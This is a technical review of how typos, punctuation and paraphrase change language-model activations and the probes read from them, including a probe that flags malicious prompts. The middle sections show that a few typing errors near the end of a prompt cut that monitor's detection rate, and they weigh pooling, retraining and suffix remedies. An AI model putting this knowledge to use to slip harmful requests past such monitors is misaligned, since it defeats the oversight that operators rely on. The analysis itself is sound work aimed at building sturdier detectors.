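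Another quick check is to compare the prompts using a separate embedding model, which turns each text into one vector. Romanou and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between original and edited prompts. To judge whether 0.962 is evidence that meaning was kept, the researcher also needs the average for edits that change the meaning, because adding "not" to a prompt may leave the two vectors almost as close.

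Checking whether the model gives the same answer is easy to automate, but it tests the model's behaviour rather than the prompt's meaning. "Is 17 prime?" and "Is 19 prime?" are different questions with the same answer. An edit can also keep the meaning of a prompt but change the model's answer.

### How often harmless edits change answers

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, built 677 pairs of original and edited problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names with random alternatives. In the other 336 they changed how numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars" or from "60%" to "60 percent". They discarded pairs in which the change made the problem ambiguous. Three chat models answered both versions, always choosing the most probable next token. A pair counted as a flip if the model got the original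 right and the edited version wrong.

| Model | All pairs | Name swaps | Number formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates are high for edits that few readers would notice, but they count only changes from right to wrong. When a problem is near the limit of what a model can solve, an edit may also turn a wrong answer into a right one, and overall accuracy would then fall by less than the flip rate. *Brittlebench*, by Romanou and colleagues, reports overall accuracy, and paraphrasing entire questions changed the Llama and Qwen models' average scores by at most about three percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples. The tasks were multiple-choice, so the results aren't directly comparable, but gains and losses could be cancelling out.

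Because of the flips, a stability test that keeps only behaviour-preserving edits can lose much of its data. On Mistral, it would lose at least 63% of the number-format pairs. The remaining pairs may also be easier problems, which is another reason to report both groups.

### Control edits

Along with edits that keep the meaning, a test set needs edits that change it, to measure discrimination, and repeated runs of the original prompt, to measure noise.

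Edits that change the meaning should be as close as possible in size and position to the ones that preserve it. Changing "The shop is open" to "The shop is not open" adds one token between "is" and "open", and so does an extra space in the same place. If the method's output changes equally in both cases, the method isn't distinguishing a reversed meaning from an extra space. Adding "not" is safer in a statement than in a question, because "Is it safe?" and "Is it not safe?" are requests for nearly the same information. Edits meant to change the meaning also need the meaning checks, because one that accidentally preserves it makes the method look worse than it is.

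Unrelated prompts show how far the output can move when nearly everything differs. Some of them should match the original in length and punctuation.

Running the original prompt repeatedly measures numerical noise. Even without random sampling, a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles several prompts at once, and the order affects the rounding. The researcher can run the prompt alone and then alongside longer prompts to see how much the output changes. The researcher can also compare the original and altered prompts' activations before the first edited token, which should be identical except for this rounding.

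Leaving out repeated runs makes the effect of edits look larger. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in whether answers are correct into three parts: differences between questions, the effect of edits, and differences between runs. They ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of edits from differences between runs. Their estimate of the share due to edits, roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, is therefore an upper limit.

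### Mistakes in choosing edits

Synonyms chosen automatically often have the wrong sense. Some tests of sparse features take synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database that lists both "purchase" and "bribe" under "buy". "Can I buy a sofa?" could therefore become "Can I bribe a sofa?", and a person or a judge model has to see the whole sentence to reject it. Removing a capital letter can also change a word's sense, as when "Python", usually the programming language, becomes "python", which may be a snake.

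Paraphrases are often longer than the originals. If they all are, the researcher can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of length. The set should include some paraphrases that are the same length as the originals, and the researcher can check whether the output changes more as the difference in length grows.

Editing only the readout position is another common mistake. Ten changes to the final punctuation will make a last-token probe look very unstable, but they won't show how it responds to a typo near the start. An average over all the tokens will look stable on the same ten edits because each edit affects only a small part of the average. Edits near the beginning, middle and end of the prompt allow a fairer comparison.

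### A test set for one prompt

The original prompt is "The shop is open until 6, so can I buy a sofa at 5?" The correct answer is yes. It has 16 tokens if each word and number forms one token with the space before it and each punctuation mark is a token of its own. Actual tokenisers may differ, so the researcher should print the token IDs first. All of these edited versions have the same correct answer:

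| Edit | Prompt | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | The shop is open until 6, so can I buy a sofa at 5 | 15 |
| Inner punctuation | The shop is open until 6 so can I buy a sofa at 5? | 15 |
| Capitals | the shop is open until 6, so can I buy a sofa at 5? | 16 |
| Spacing | The shop is [two spaces] open until 6, so can I buy a sofa at 5? | 17 |
| Typo | The shop is open until 6, so can I buy a sfoa at 5? | 17 or more |
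| Synonym | The shop is open until 6, so can I purchase a sofa at 5? | 16 |
| Number format | The shop is open until 6, so can I buy a sofa at five? | 16 |
| Word order | The shop is open until 6, so at 5 can I buy a sofa? | 16 |
| Paraphrase, same length | The shop closes at 6, so is 5 early enough to buy a sofa? | 16 |
| Paraphrase, longer | If the shop closes at 6, will I be able to buy a sofa there at 5? | 19 |
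| Prompt template | Question: The shop is open until 6, so can I buy a sofa at 5? Answer: | 20 |
| Different tokens | The original text, with "sofa" as "so" and "fa" | 17 |

The controls change the meaning, and each of the first five is a close match for one of the edits above:

| Control | Compare with | Tokens | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is not open until 6, so can I buy a sofa at 5? | Spacing | 17 | No |
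| The shop is open until 6, so can I buy a soda at 5? | Typo | 16 | Yes, if it sells drinks |
| The shop is open until 6, so can I sell a sofa at 5? | Synonym | 16 | Depends on the shop |
| The shop is open until 6, so can I buy a sofa at 7? | Number format | 16 | No |
| The shop is open until 5, so can I buy a sofa at 6? | Word order | 16 | No |
| The recipe is for 4, so how much flour do I need for 9? | Unrelated, same length | 16 | Two and a quarter times as much |
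| Write a short poem about rain. | Unrelated, different form | 7 | Any suitable poem |

The researcher also runs the original prompt five times alone and five times alongside longer prompts. If the output of a topic probe changes more for "sfoa" than for "soda", the probe is responding more to spelling than to what the customer wants to buy. The output of a probe that predicts whether the answer is yes should change little for either word, but a lot when the 5 becomes a 7.

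## Probes that read one token, and how far an edit reaches

Many probes read a single token, usually the last one in the user's message or the marker that follows it. An edit elsewhere in the prompt affects such a probe only if it changes the activations at that token. David and colleagues measured how far an edit's effect extends, then tested how much typing errors degrade the performance of a probe that detects malicious prompts.

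### A large turn that fades

They took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard at up to four places in each prompt. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so that each token in the edited prompt had a counterpart in the clean one. They then compared the two prompts' activations at the misspelt token in four layers each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

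Typos turned the vectors by an average of 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer (cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.56). The vectors' lengths barely changed, and the turn was no larger in late layers than in early ones. The angle varied a lot from typo to typo, with standard deviations of 10° to 24°.

Activations at later tokens move much less. In Llama, the angle falls below 15% of its starting value within about ten tokens, so a turn of 50° shrinks to less than 7.5°. The other two models show the same pattern at the deepest layer measured, although in Qwen's middle layers the angle rises again in places before it falls.

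The effects of several typos add up. When two typos were about two tokens apart, their combined effect on the following tokens was about 1.6 times that of the first typo alone. When they were 15 or 25 tokens apart, the second typo caused a new spike, and the effect then settled at 1.8 to 2 times that of a single typo.

The table shows how far different edits turn the activation at the end-of-turn marker, at layer 31 of Llama:

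| Edit | Distance to the marker | Turn at the marker | Share of the angle between unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | 10 tokens | 4.7° | 14% |
| Missing space after punctuation | 10 tokens | 3.4° | 10% |
| Final "?" becomes "." | 1 token | 7.9° | 23% |
| Final "?" becomes "/" | 1 token | 26.4° | 76% |
| Unrelated prompts | | 34.6° | 100% |

The turn of about 50° at the misspelt token isn't comparable with the 34.6° between unrelated prompts, because the two angles were measured at different positions. The 34.6° was measured at the marker, where every prompt has the same token, so even unrelated prompts have something in common there. A typo replaces one token with another, so a fair baseline for the 50° would be the angle between two different words in the middle of a prompt. Zenity Labs' *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't*, a post from the security company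 that employs the researchers, compares the two angles directly and concludes that one typo moves an activation further than a change of subject does. When both effects are measured at the marker, a typo ten tokens back has about a seventh of the effect of switching to an unrelated prompt.

Edits to short prompts tend to change the marker's activation more, because the whole message lies close to the marker. Changing "What is the capital of France?" to "What is the capital of Crance?" rotated the activation by 44.2°. The model answered "Paris" both times, but with the misspelt version it added that the user probably meant France, so some of the rotation may reflect a real difference in how the model handled the question.

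### Why later tokens change less

Later tokens keep their own embeddings, so a typo can affect them only through attention. If a later token puts 5% of its attention on the misspelt word, the other 95% goes to other tokens. David and colleagues attribute the decay to this dilution, but they did not test the explanation by altering the attention weights.

The model may also partly repair the word before later tokens draw on it. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B with words that normally form a single token. They split each word into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts" for "cats", and checked at every layer whether the embedding closest to the last piece's activation was that of the whole word. At the best layer, around the 15th, this was true for more than 80% of the words. When they added a typo instead of a clean split, the figure was about 40%, and 66% of the misspelt words matched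 the correct spelling in at least one layer.

In the first two layers, the last token of a split word attends more to the tokens just before it than a whole-word token does, and in the following layers it attends less. By the middle layers, a later token that attends to a misspelt word can often retrieve something close to the intended word.

However, the repair is incomplete. If the model fully restored each word, the 50° turn at the misspelt token should shrink in the middle layers, but David and colleagues found no such trend. Their result is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' because an activation can be closer to "cats" than to any other word and still be far from where the correct spelling would have put it. Kaplan and colleagues also used different typos, which usually split the word into several tokens.

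### Why final punctuation matters more

A final question mark sits right before the marker, so the effect of changing it has only one token over which to fade. Replacing it with a full stop turned the activation at the punctuation mark by 24.7°, and replacing it with a slash turned it by 59.9°. One token later, at the marker, 32% and 44% of those angles remained, respectively. When David and colleagues scaled the curves to the same starting height, the effects of the two punctuation edits faded about as quickly as that of a wrong letter. Changes to final punctuation therefore fade like other edits, and matter more only because they are right next to the marker.

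Punctuation tokens may also hold more information about the prompt than other tokens. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) trained a copy of a language model to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations. Across several OPT, Phi and Llama models, the copy did best with punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst with nouns. If the activation at a question mark contains a summary of the question, the marker may rely heavily on that summary.

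Razzhigaev and colleagues also removed all punctuation from two benchmarks. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test that hides facts in up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The models evidently make some use of punctuation, but removing it also takes away information about where sentences and clauses end. Neither experiment changes only the final mark. The slash may have a large effect simply because messages rarely end with one.

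### What typing errors cost a probe

David and colleagues trained a linear probe on the marker's activation at layer 31 of Llama. Their data came from 29 public datasets with 168,440 prompts in all, about a third of them malicious. They divided the prompts into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. They trained the probes only on clean prompts.

At test time they added up to five typing errors to each prompt: a wrong letter in the last word, a wrong letter a few words earlier, a misplaced capital, a full stop added or removed at the end, and a full stop in place of a final question mark. Zenity Labs illustrates the earlier-word typo with "reset my accpunt now". The errors changed an average of 3.3 characters per prompt. Each error is ordinary, but most fall close to the marker, so the combination is a stress test rather than a sample of how people type.

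| Test prompts | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9980 | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| With typing errors | 0.9925 | 85.4% | 96.7% |

The AUC barely changes, but the share of malicious prompts that the probe misses at a 1% FPR rises from 2.6% to 14.6%. Resetting the threshold does not solve this, because the 14.6% already uses a threshold set for a 1% FPR on the edited prompts.

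A new threshold may not help. For example, suppose a probe scores 100 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones. Two harmless prompts score 0.70 and 0.40, and the rest score below 0.30. Eight harmful prompts score above 0.90, and the other two score 0.60 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.50 catches all ten harmful prompts and flags one harmless one, an FPR of 1%. The harmful prompt scores higher in 998 of the 1,000 harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.998.

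Now typos lower the two weakest harmful scores to 0.35. Each then ranks below one more harmless prompt than before, so the AUC drops only to 0.996. But at a 1% FPR, the probe now catches eight of the ten harmful prompts. A threshold of 0.32 would catch all ten but flag two harmless prompts instead of one.

The real probe shows a similar trade-off. Even at a 5% FPR, it catches fewer of the edited malicious prompts than it caught of the clean ones at a 1% FPR. Most scores barely move, and the median change is zero for both malicious and harmless prompts. The drop in performance comes from a minority of prompts. Scores for the worst-hit 5% of malicious prompts fall by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

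A more powerful classifier reading the same token does not help. David and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which lost 12.5 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe.

### Whether the model understood the edited prompts

These losses count against the probe only if the edited prompts still mean the same thing. David and colleagues had all three models answer 100 prompts, half ordinary and half malicious. Each prompt came in a clean version, a version with errors near the end, and a version with a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each model's answers to the edited prompts with its answers to the clean ones, judging whether the model had understood the same request and whether the answers were the same in substance.

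Over 594 pairs, the model had understood the same request in 94.6% and gave an equivalent answer in 76.6%. Zenity Labs presents the 76.6% as the result for errors near the end, but it covers both kinds of edit. Averaging the paper's detailed results separately gives:

| Edit | Same request understood | Equivalent answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors near the end | 99% | 88% |
| Typo in every second word | 91% | 66% |

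For Llama, the model with the probe, 82% of answers were equivalent after errors near the end of the prompt. Nearly one in five changed in substance, although David and colleagues describe the model's behaviour as holding steady while its activations move. Among the malicious prompts, the models switched between refusing and complying in 27 of 294 pairs, 12 times towards refusal and 15 times towards compliance.

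Errors near the end of the prompt almost always left the user's request intact, so the extra misses are real mistakes if the probe is used as a monitor. It is less clear whether the probe is also wrong about the model's internal state, because David and colleagues did not check whether the misses occur mostly on prompts where the model's answer changed.

### Pooling and training on edited text

Averaging over more tokens dilutes the effect of an edit that affects only a few of them. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token, and max pooling keeps the highest scores. Both can ignore a token that has become uninformative.

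The table shows the change in TPR at a 1% FPR, in percentage points, for each alternative on Llama. David and colleagues tested the last two remedies only on errors near the end.

| Probe | Errors near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, marker only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small network, averaged over the whole message | −0.3 | −16.8 |
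| Attention pooling | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Max pooling | −0.5 | −3.9 |
| Marker only, trained on edited text | −3.7 | |
| Marker only, after a fixed suffix | −0.6 | |

Reading more tokens nearly eliminates the loss from errors near the end. It protects less well against typos spread through the message, because they change a large share of the activations at once. The probe that averages over the whole message does worst on these typos, although it did best on errors near the end, so a developer who had tested only errors near the end would have picked the wrong design for badly typed messages.

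David and colleagues say the 16.8-point loss occurs because averaging gives corrupted tokens the same weight as clean ones. That cannot be the whole reason, because averaging the last 16 tokens also weights them equally and loses only 4.5 points. The two probes differ in how many tokens they read, what type of classifier they use and how the researchers trained them. The ranking of the three best probes on widespread typos is uncertain, because attention pooling's loss varied by 1.8 points between the five test splits, more than the gap between it and the average of 16 tokens.

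Retraining a probe on edited text doesn't change which token it reads. David and colleagues added errors near the end of each training prompt, randomly including or omitting each of four kinds but always using at least one. The retrained probe caught 93.8% of edited malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, up from 85.4%, and did as well as before on clean prompts. It recovered about 70% of the detection rate lost to the edits while reading the same activations, so much of the information was still in them. The original probe had missed it because its weights suited only clean text.

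Some errors remain difficult even though the probe has seen them in training. Replacing a final full stop with a slash is enough to lower the TPR to 93.8%, the same TPR as with all five typing errors together. The method also requires the developer to guess what kinds of errors users will make.

### Reading after a fixed suffix

Another option is to add text after the user's message and read the probe at the end of the added text, where the effect of a typo has had time to fade. David and colleagues used a neutral suffix of about 30 tokens that asks the model to reflect on the message and give a complete answer, and they retrained the probe at the new position.

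This does not have to affect the answer the user receives. While processing a prompt, a model stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. The system processes the user's message, adds the suffix and reads the probe. It then deletes the suffix's entries from the cache and generates the answer from the end of the original message.

With the suffix, the probe caught 99.3% of clean malicious prompts and 98.7% of edited ones at a 1% false positive rate, so the loss from typing errors shrank from 12.0 points to 0.6. Distance is only part of the reason, because moving the same suffix from the user's turn to a separate system message roughly halved the remaining angle even though the distance was similar.

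The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds to a request processed alone on the graphics processor used in the test. When 32 short prompts were processed together, it added 71 milliseconds to the original 201, an increase of about a third. For the longest prompts, the increase was about 3%.

### Prompts from datasets the probe has not seen

All of these figures come from test prompts that resemble the training data. To check how well the probes generalise, David and colleagues held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others. Seven of the datasets contained both malicious and harmless prompts, so they could compute the TPR at a 1% FPR for these. The linear probe averaged 38.9% on clean text, compared with 97.4% in the earlier test. Changing the dataset therefore reduced performance much more than the typing errors did.

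Typing errors lowered the 38.9% by another 3.5 points. That small drop understates their effect, because a probe that already misses most positives has little room to get worse. On two datasets where the probe still worked well, its TPR fell by 8.1 points from 93.5% and by 11.2 points from 82.4%.

The suffix raised the average TPR on clean prompts to 47.2%, but the loss from typos grew slightly, to 4.5 points. The probe still did better overall with the suffix, reaching about 43% on edited prompts against 35% without it. However, the near-complete protection from typos did not carry over to new datasets.

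The wording of the suffix also matters. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compared several suffixes on 13 benchmarks using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, again leaving out the dataset under test. One suffix stated an irrelevant fact, and another asked the model to read the message carefully. A third asked it to classify the message as A or B without defining the labels, and a fourth asked it to classify the message as malicious or benign.

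Asking for a classification raised average AUC the most. On Llama, the A/B suffix raised it by 3.6 points and the malicious/benign suffix by 3.8, while the irrelevant fact and the request to read carefully made almost no difference. At a 1% FPR, the malicious/benign suffix raised Llama's TPR by 19.6 points, but the A/B suffix lowered it by 8.4 and the request to read carefully lowered it by 9.1. An operator who compared the two classification suffixes only by AUC would have missed this 28-point difference in their TPR.

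The 9.1-point drop seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which a similar neutral suffix raised the same model's TPR on unseen datasets by 8.4 points. The benchmarks, harmless prompts and exact wording differed, so whether a neutral suffix helps or hurts may depend on the setting. David and Fomin found smaller gains on Qwen, where the probe was already strong. They also tested pooled probes, and the suffixes improved the AUC in 92% of the combinations of model, probe and wording. They did not test typos and relied on the earlier study for the claim that a suffix protects against them.

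Both studies come from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and has an interest in probes that work. The evidence that the effect fades with distance comes from three models, but the figures for probe losses and remedies under typing errors come only from Llama. Those probes all read only the last layer. The experiments also don't show how much of the loss comes from a different token and how much from words splitting into more tokens.

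### Truth probes on unfamiliar text

Retraining the malicious-prompt probe on edited prompts recovered most of its lost performance, which suggests that the problem lay more in the probe's weights than in the activations. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used retraining to investigate the same question for truth probes. It argues that if a new probe trained on edited statements still cannot separate true from false, the model's own representation must have weakened.

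They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families on four datasets of statements or answered questions. The edits included one to five random character changes, stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters, word order in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translation into French and Spanish. For each version of a dataset, they trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the final token's activations. They also asked the model directly whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers.

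To measure how unfamiliar the text was, they used perplexity. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Text that is harder for the model to predict has a higher perplexity. Haller and colleagues checked this measure on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences rarer in that data.

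On simple true or false statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with the original text on Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of that relationship for the neural-network probe, where a more negative number means a faster fall:

| Model | Simple statements | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
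| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |

Haller and colleagues call these standardised slopes, but some fall outside the range from −1 to 1, which is impossible for a slope with a single predictor standardised on both axes. The slopes must therefore be on some other scale, and their signs and rough order are safer to rely on than their sizes.

The pattern is clear for Llama and OLMo but not for Gemma, whose slopes on exam questions are no larger than their standard errors. Gemma may not be more robust, though. For Gemma 3 4B, the linear probe's slopes and standard errors are 0.00 on all four datasets, which a probe that never did better than chance would also give. Haller and colleagues excluded the smallest Llama model from their comparison of sizes for a similar reason, since its AUC was only 0.59 to begin with.

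Familiarity does not explain all the results. Translation sharply reduced the AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Adding "not" to the statements, which reverses their truth value, did not affect either retrained probe. Earlier researchers found that probes trained on ordinary statements fail on negated ones, so that failure seems to come from the trained probe rather than the model's activations.

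There is some evidence that the other edits affect the model itself. The direct question about correctness uses no trained probe, and its AUC also fell as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.64 on simple statements for Llama 3.1 8B. Haller and colleagues repeated the test on exam questions that this model answered correctly in their original wording, and the AUC fell at about the same rate. But the model may have got some of the edited versions wrong.

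Reading only the final token may exaggerate the effect of an edit. In the typo study, pooled probes recovered information that was no longer clear in the last token, and Haller and colleagues did not try pooling. They also chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the edited versions, although a model may need more layers to assemble misspelt words. Some of the edits are far heavier than ordinary typos, and five random character changes in a short statement can destroy the name or number that makes it true. The results support the view that heavy edits make truth harder to read from the final token, but they do not establish that the model has lost the knowledge.

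### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search is a way to train a truth probe without labels. The researcher adds "Yes" and "No" to each statement and extracts both activations. Training then looks for a linear probe whose scores for the two versions, p(yes) and p(no), minimise:

(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1. The second is small when either score is close to zero, which prevents the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

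*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied this method to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. In one dataset, the statements in each pair differ by the word "not". Another also includes pairs whose safe statement is worded independently. A third replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A neutral illustration is "The water is not safe" and "The water is ttt safe".

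One of their measures, the contradiction index, is high when the probe agrees with both statements in a pair or rejects both:

contradiction = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no)

The index is 0.17 when the safe statement scores 0.92 and 0.08 and the harmful one scores 0.11 and 0.89. In the larger models, the average index differed by only 0.073 between the two ways of forming pairs, but by 0.322 when "ttt" replaced "not". Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to paraphrase and sensitive to meaning.

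The evidence for sensitivity to meaning is stronger than the evidence for robustness to paraphrase. The comparison covers only layers where the probe was right at least 62.5% of the time, and it compares the averages of two collections of pairs. The datasets also overlap in type, since the one with independently worded statements contains negations. The comparison does not follow any one statement through several wordings, so similar averages could hide large changes in the scores of individual statements.

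## Cosine similarity between raw activations

A probe can learn to ignore directions in activation space that are unrelated to its labels, but cosine similarity has no weights to train. Every coordinate counts according to its size, whether it reflects the prompt's meaning or its final punctuation mark. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by deleting question marks, and they used the result to argue for their own method, FlowLens, which is based on principal components.

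### The question-mark experiment

They took 450 questions from XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and made a second version of each without the question mark. They ran both versions through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one prompt at a time, and saved the last token's activation at every layer. Then, separately for each layer and each group of 450, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts:

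average cosine = (1 / number of pairs) Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations of two different prompts, and 450 prompts make 101,025 pairs. With the question mark, the average cosine similarity falls from 1.0 at the start of the model to 0.6 at the end. Without it, the average rises from 0.0 to 0.6. A researcher with only the first set of prompts would conclude that the model makes the activations of different questions less similar as it processes them, and one with only the second set would conclude the opposite.

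Both curves follow from which token comes last. The prompts had no chat template, so those with a question mark all end in the same token. Before the first layer, the last activation is just the embedding of "?", which is identical across all 450 prompts, so the cosine similarity must be 1. Without the question mark, the prompts end in many different words, whose embeddings point in largely unrelated directions. Attention then brings in information from the rest of each question, which makes the "?" activations less alike. For the prompts without the question mark, the average similarity rises because the layers also add something common to all the prompts. By the end, the two groups have the same average, so the choice of last token matters most in the early layers.

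Deleting a question mark doesn't change the activations before it, so if Liu and colleagues had kept the question marks and read the activations one token earlier, they would have obtained the second curve, apart from rounding. Their experiment therefore compares two readout positions.

It also never compares a prompt with its own edited version, such as "Can you describe this situation?" with and without the question mark, because each group's average covers only pairs of different questions. If deleting the question mark applied the same 90° rotation to every activation, the similarities within the group would stay the same and the curve would not change. The curves can show that a claim about the whole group is unstable, but not how far any one prompt's activation moves.

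### What FlowLens does

FlowLens takes the last token's activation at every layer for a set of prompts, subtracts the average and finds the principal components. Liu and colleagues keep three components because a method called TwoNN gave an estimate of 2.98 dimensions. TwoNN estimates how many dimensions a cloud of points really has from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that such estimates fall far below the true value when that value is high, and that the size of the error changes from layer to layer. The 2.98 estimate is therefore weak support for keeping three components.

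On TruthfulQA, a set of general questions unrelated to safety training, the projected activations of several chat models formed smooth curves, with the points in order of layer. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on data with increasing shares of safety examples, in which the model refuses a harmful request. They compared each version's third component with that of the version trained on no safety examples. The cosine similarity between these components, rather than between activations, is 1 by definition with no safety examples and falls to 0.75 when all the data are safety examples. Over the same range, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses rises from 63% to 97%.

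For the question-mark test, they fitted the components to both groups of prompts together and projected every prompt onto the first component. They report that the projections with and without the question mark correlate above 0.98 "across all layers", and conclude that FlowLens is stable where cosine similarity is not.

### Does the FlowLens result hold up?

Fitting both groups together guarantees that they share an axis, so the experiment cannot show whether the components would change if a researcher had only one version of the prompts. The paper's theoretical argument is about that case.

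It is also unclear which values are being correlated, because Liu and colleagues describe the data table in two ways. In the first, each row holds one prompt at one layer. With 900 prompts and 32 layers, this stacked table has 28,800 rows and 4,096 columns, and each prompt has a separate position on the first component for every layer. In the second, which they describe for the question-mark test, each row joins all of a prompt's layers end to end. This wide table has 900 rows and 131,072 columns, and each prompt has only one position on the first component. Researchers using the wide table therefore can't compare how prompts' positions change across layers unless they split the component into one piece per layer, a step the paper does not mention.

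If they used the stacked table, depth could produce most of the correlation, because activations grow roughly a hundredfold in length from the first layer to the last. (They report this growth for Llama 3.2 1B, but that model has only 16 layers and their figures run to layer 31, so the numbers probably come from the 8B model.) Schulte and Rügamer also saw lengths grow with depth in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. Early activations therefore lie near the origin and late ones far from it, and the late ones partly share a direction, with an average cosine of 0.6. The largest difference between rows is then likely to be between early and late layers, so the first component would mostly track depth. This is an inference, because the paper does not report what the first component represents, but its plots do show the points moving outward from layer to layer.

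Two unrelated prompts could then have a correlation near 1. Suppose one has projections of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 at five successive layers and the other has 2, 2, 14, 24 and 110. The values differ by 10% to 100%, depending on the layer, but the correlation is 0.99 because both sequences rise steeply at the end.

In the wide table, each column belongs to one layer, so subtracting the average removes the general effect of depth. But activations that are 100 times longer can have 10,000 times the variance, and the first component would then mostly reflect the last few layers, where the two cosine curves also agree.

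Perhaps "across all layers" means that they computed a separate correlation over the 450 questions at each layer. That would be much better evidence, since depth could not explain the correlation. But they could not have computed one at the start of the model, where every prompt with a question mark has the same activation and there is no variation to correlate.

Correlation is a lenient measure, because it would still be 1 if the question mark moved every projection by the same amount or doubled them all. Cosine similarity would fail even this test, because one of its curves falls while the other rises.

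The larger gap is that no test shows whether the first component separates questions that differ in meaning. A method that returned only the layer number would get a perfect correlation between the two groups. In the paper's other experiments, safety prompts and general prompts follow visibly different paths, but those datasets differ in much more than meaning. In the appendix, Liu and colleagues ask for tools that ignore a prompt's meaning and react to its sentence structure. They probably swapped the two by mistake, because elsewhere they ask for outputs that stay the same when the meaning does.

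The question-mark problem doesn't affect the paper's main analyses, because they use prompts without final punctuation. Liu and colleagues could also have removed the punctuation before computing cosine similarities, but the prompts would still not share a last token, because each would end in whatever word the user put last.

### Splitting an activation into parts

A simple example shows how a shared last token affects the cosine. Suppose an activation is the sum of three orthogonal parts: one common to every prompt, one for the last token, and one for the content of the question. Let their squared lengths be 1, 6 and 3, for a total of 10. Suppose also that different last tokens give orthogonal token parts, and that different questions give orthogonal content parts.

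Two different questions that both end in "?" share the common part and the token part, so their cosine is (1 + 6)/10 = 0.7. Without the question marks, they share only the common part, so the cosine drops to 1/10 = 0.1, even though their content differs just as much as before.

A question and the same question without its question mark share the common part and the content, so their cosine is (1 + 3)/10 = 0.4, lower than the 0.7 between two unrelated questions. A search for the prompts most similar to "Is it late?" would rank an unrelated question with a question mark above "Is it late".

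A researcher can try to correct this by subtracting the average activation first, either one average over all prompts or a separate one for each group. With equal numbers of prompts in two large groups, the cosines are:

| Prompts compared | Raw | One average for all | An average per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions, both with "?" | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Different questions, both without | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 |
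| Different questions, one with and one without | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Same question, with and without | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Subtracting one average for all prompts removes the common part but only half of the "?" part, so two unrelated questions with question marks still look more alike than two versions of the same question. Subtracting a separate average for each group reverses that order. In the group with question marks, the average contains the common part and the whole "?" part, so only the content is left. In the other group, the last words differ, so their parts cancel out in the average. Each activation there keeps its own token part, which is why the two versions of the same question reach a similarity of only 0.58.

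Subtracting each group's average would also flatten both of the curves that Liu and colleagues plotted. The vectors in a group would then sum to zero, so their mean pairwise cosine would have to be close to zero whatever the prompts were. In this example, it is −1/449, or about −0.002, for a group of 450. The mean cosine would not provide information about the prompts, so the researcher would have to look at particular pairs.

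### When a few coordinates dominate

The common part can also sit in a single coordinate. For example, suppose two activations have 100 coordinates each, with the first equal to 100 in both and the other 99 forming a remainder of length 10. The cosine is 1 if the two remainders are identical, 100² / (100² + 10²) = 0.990 if they are at right angles, and 0.980 if they point in opposite directions. Differences between the prompts that appear only in the direction of the remainder can therefore change the cosine only within the range 0.98 to 1.

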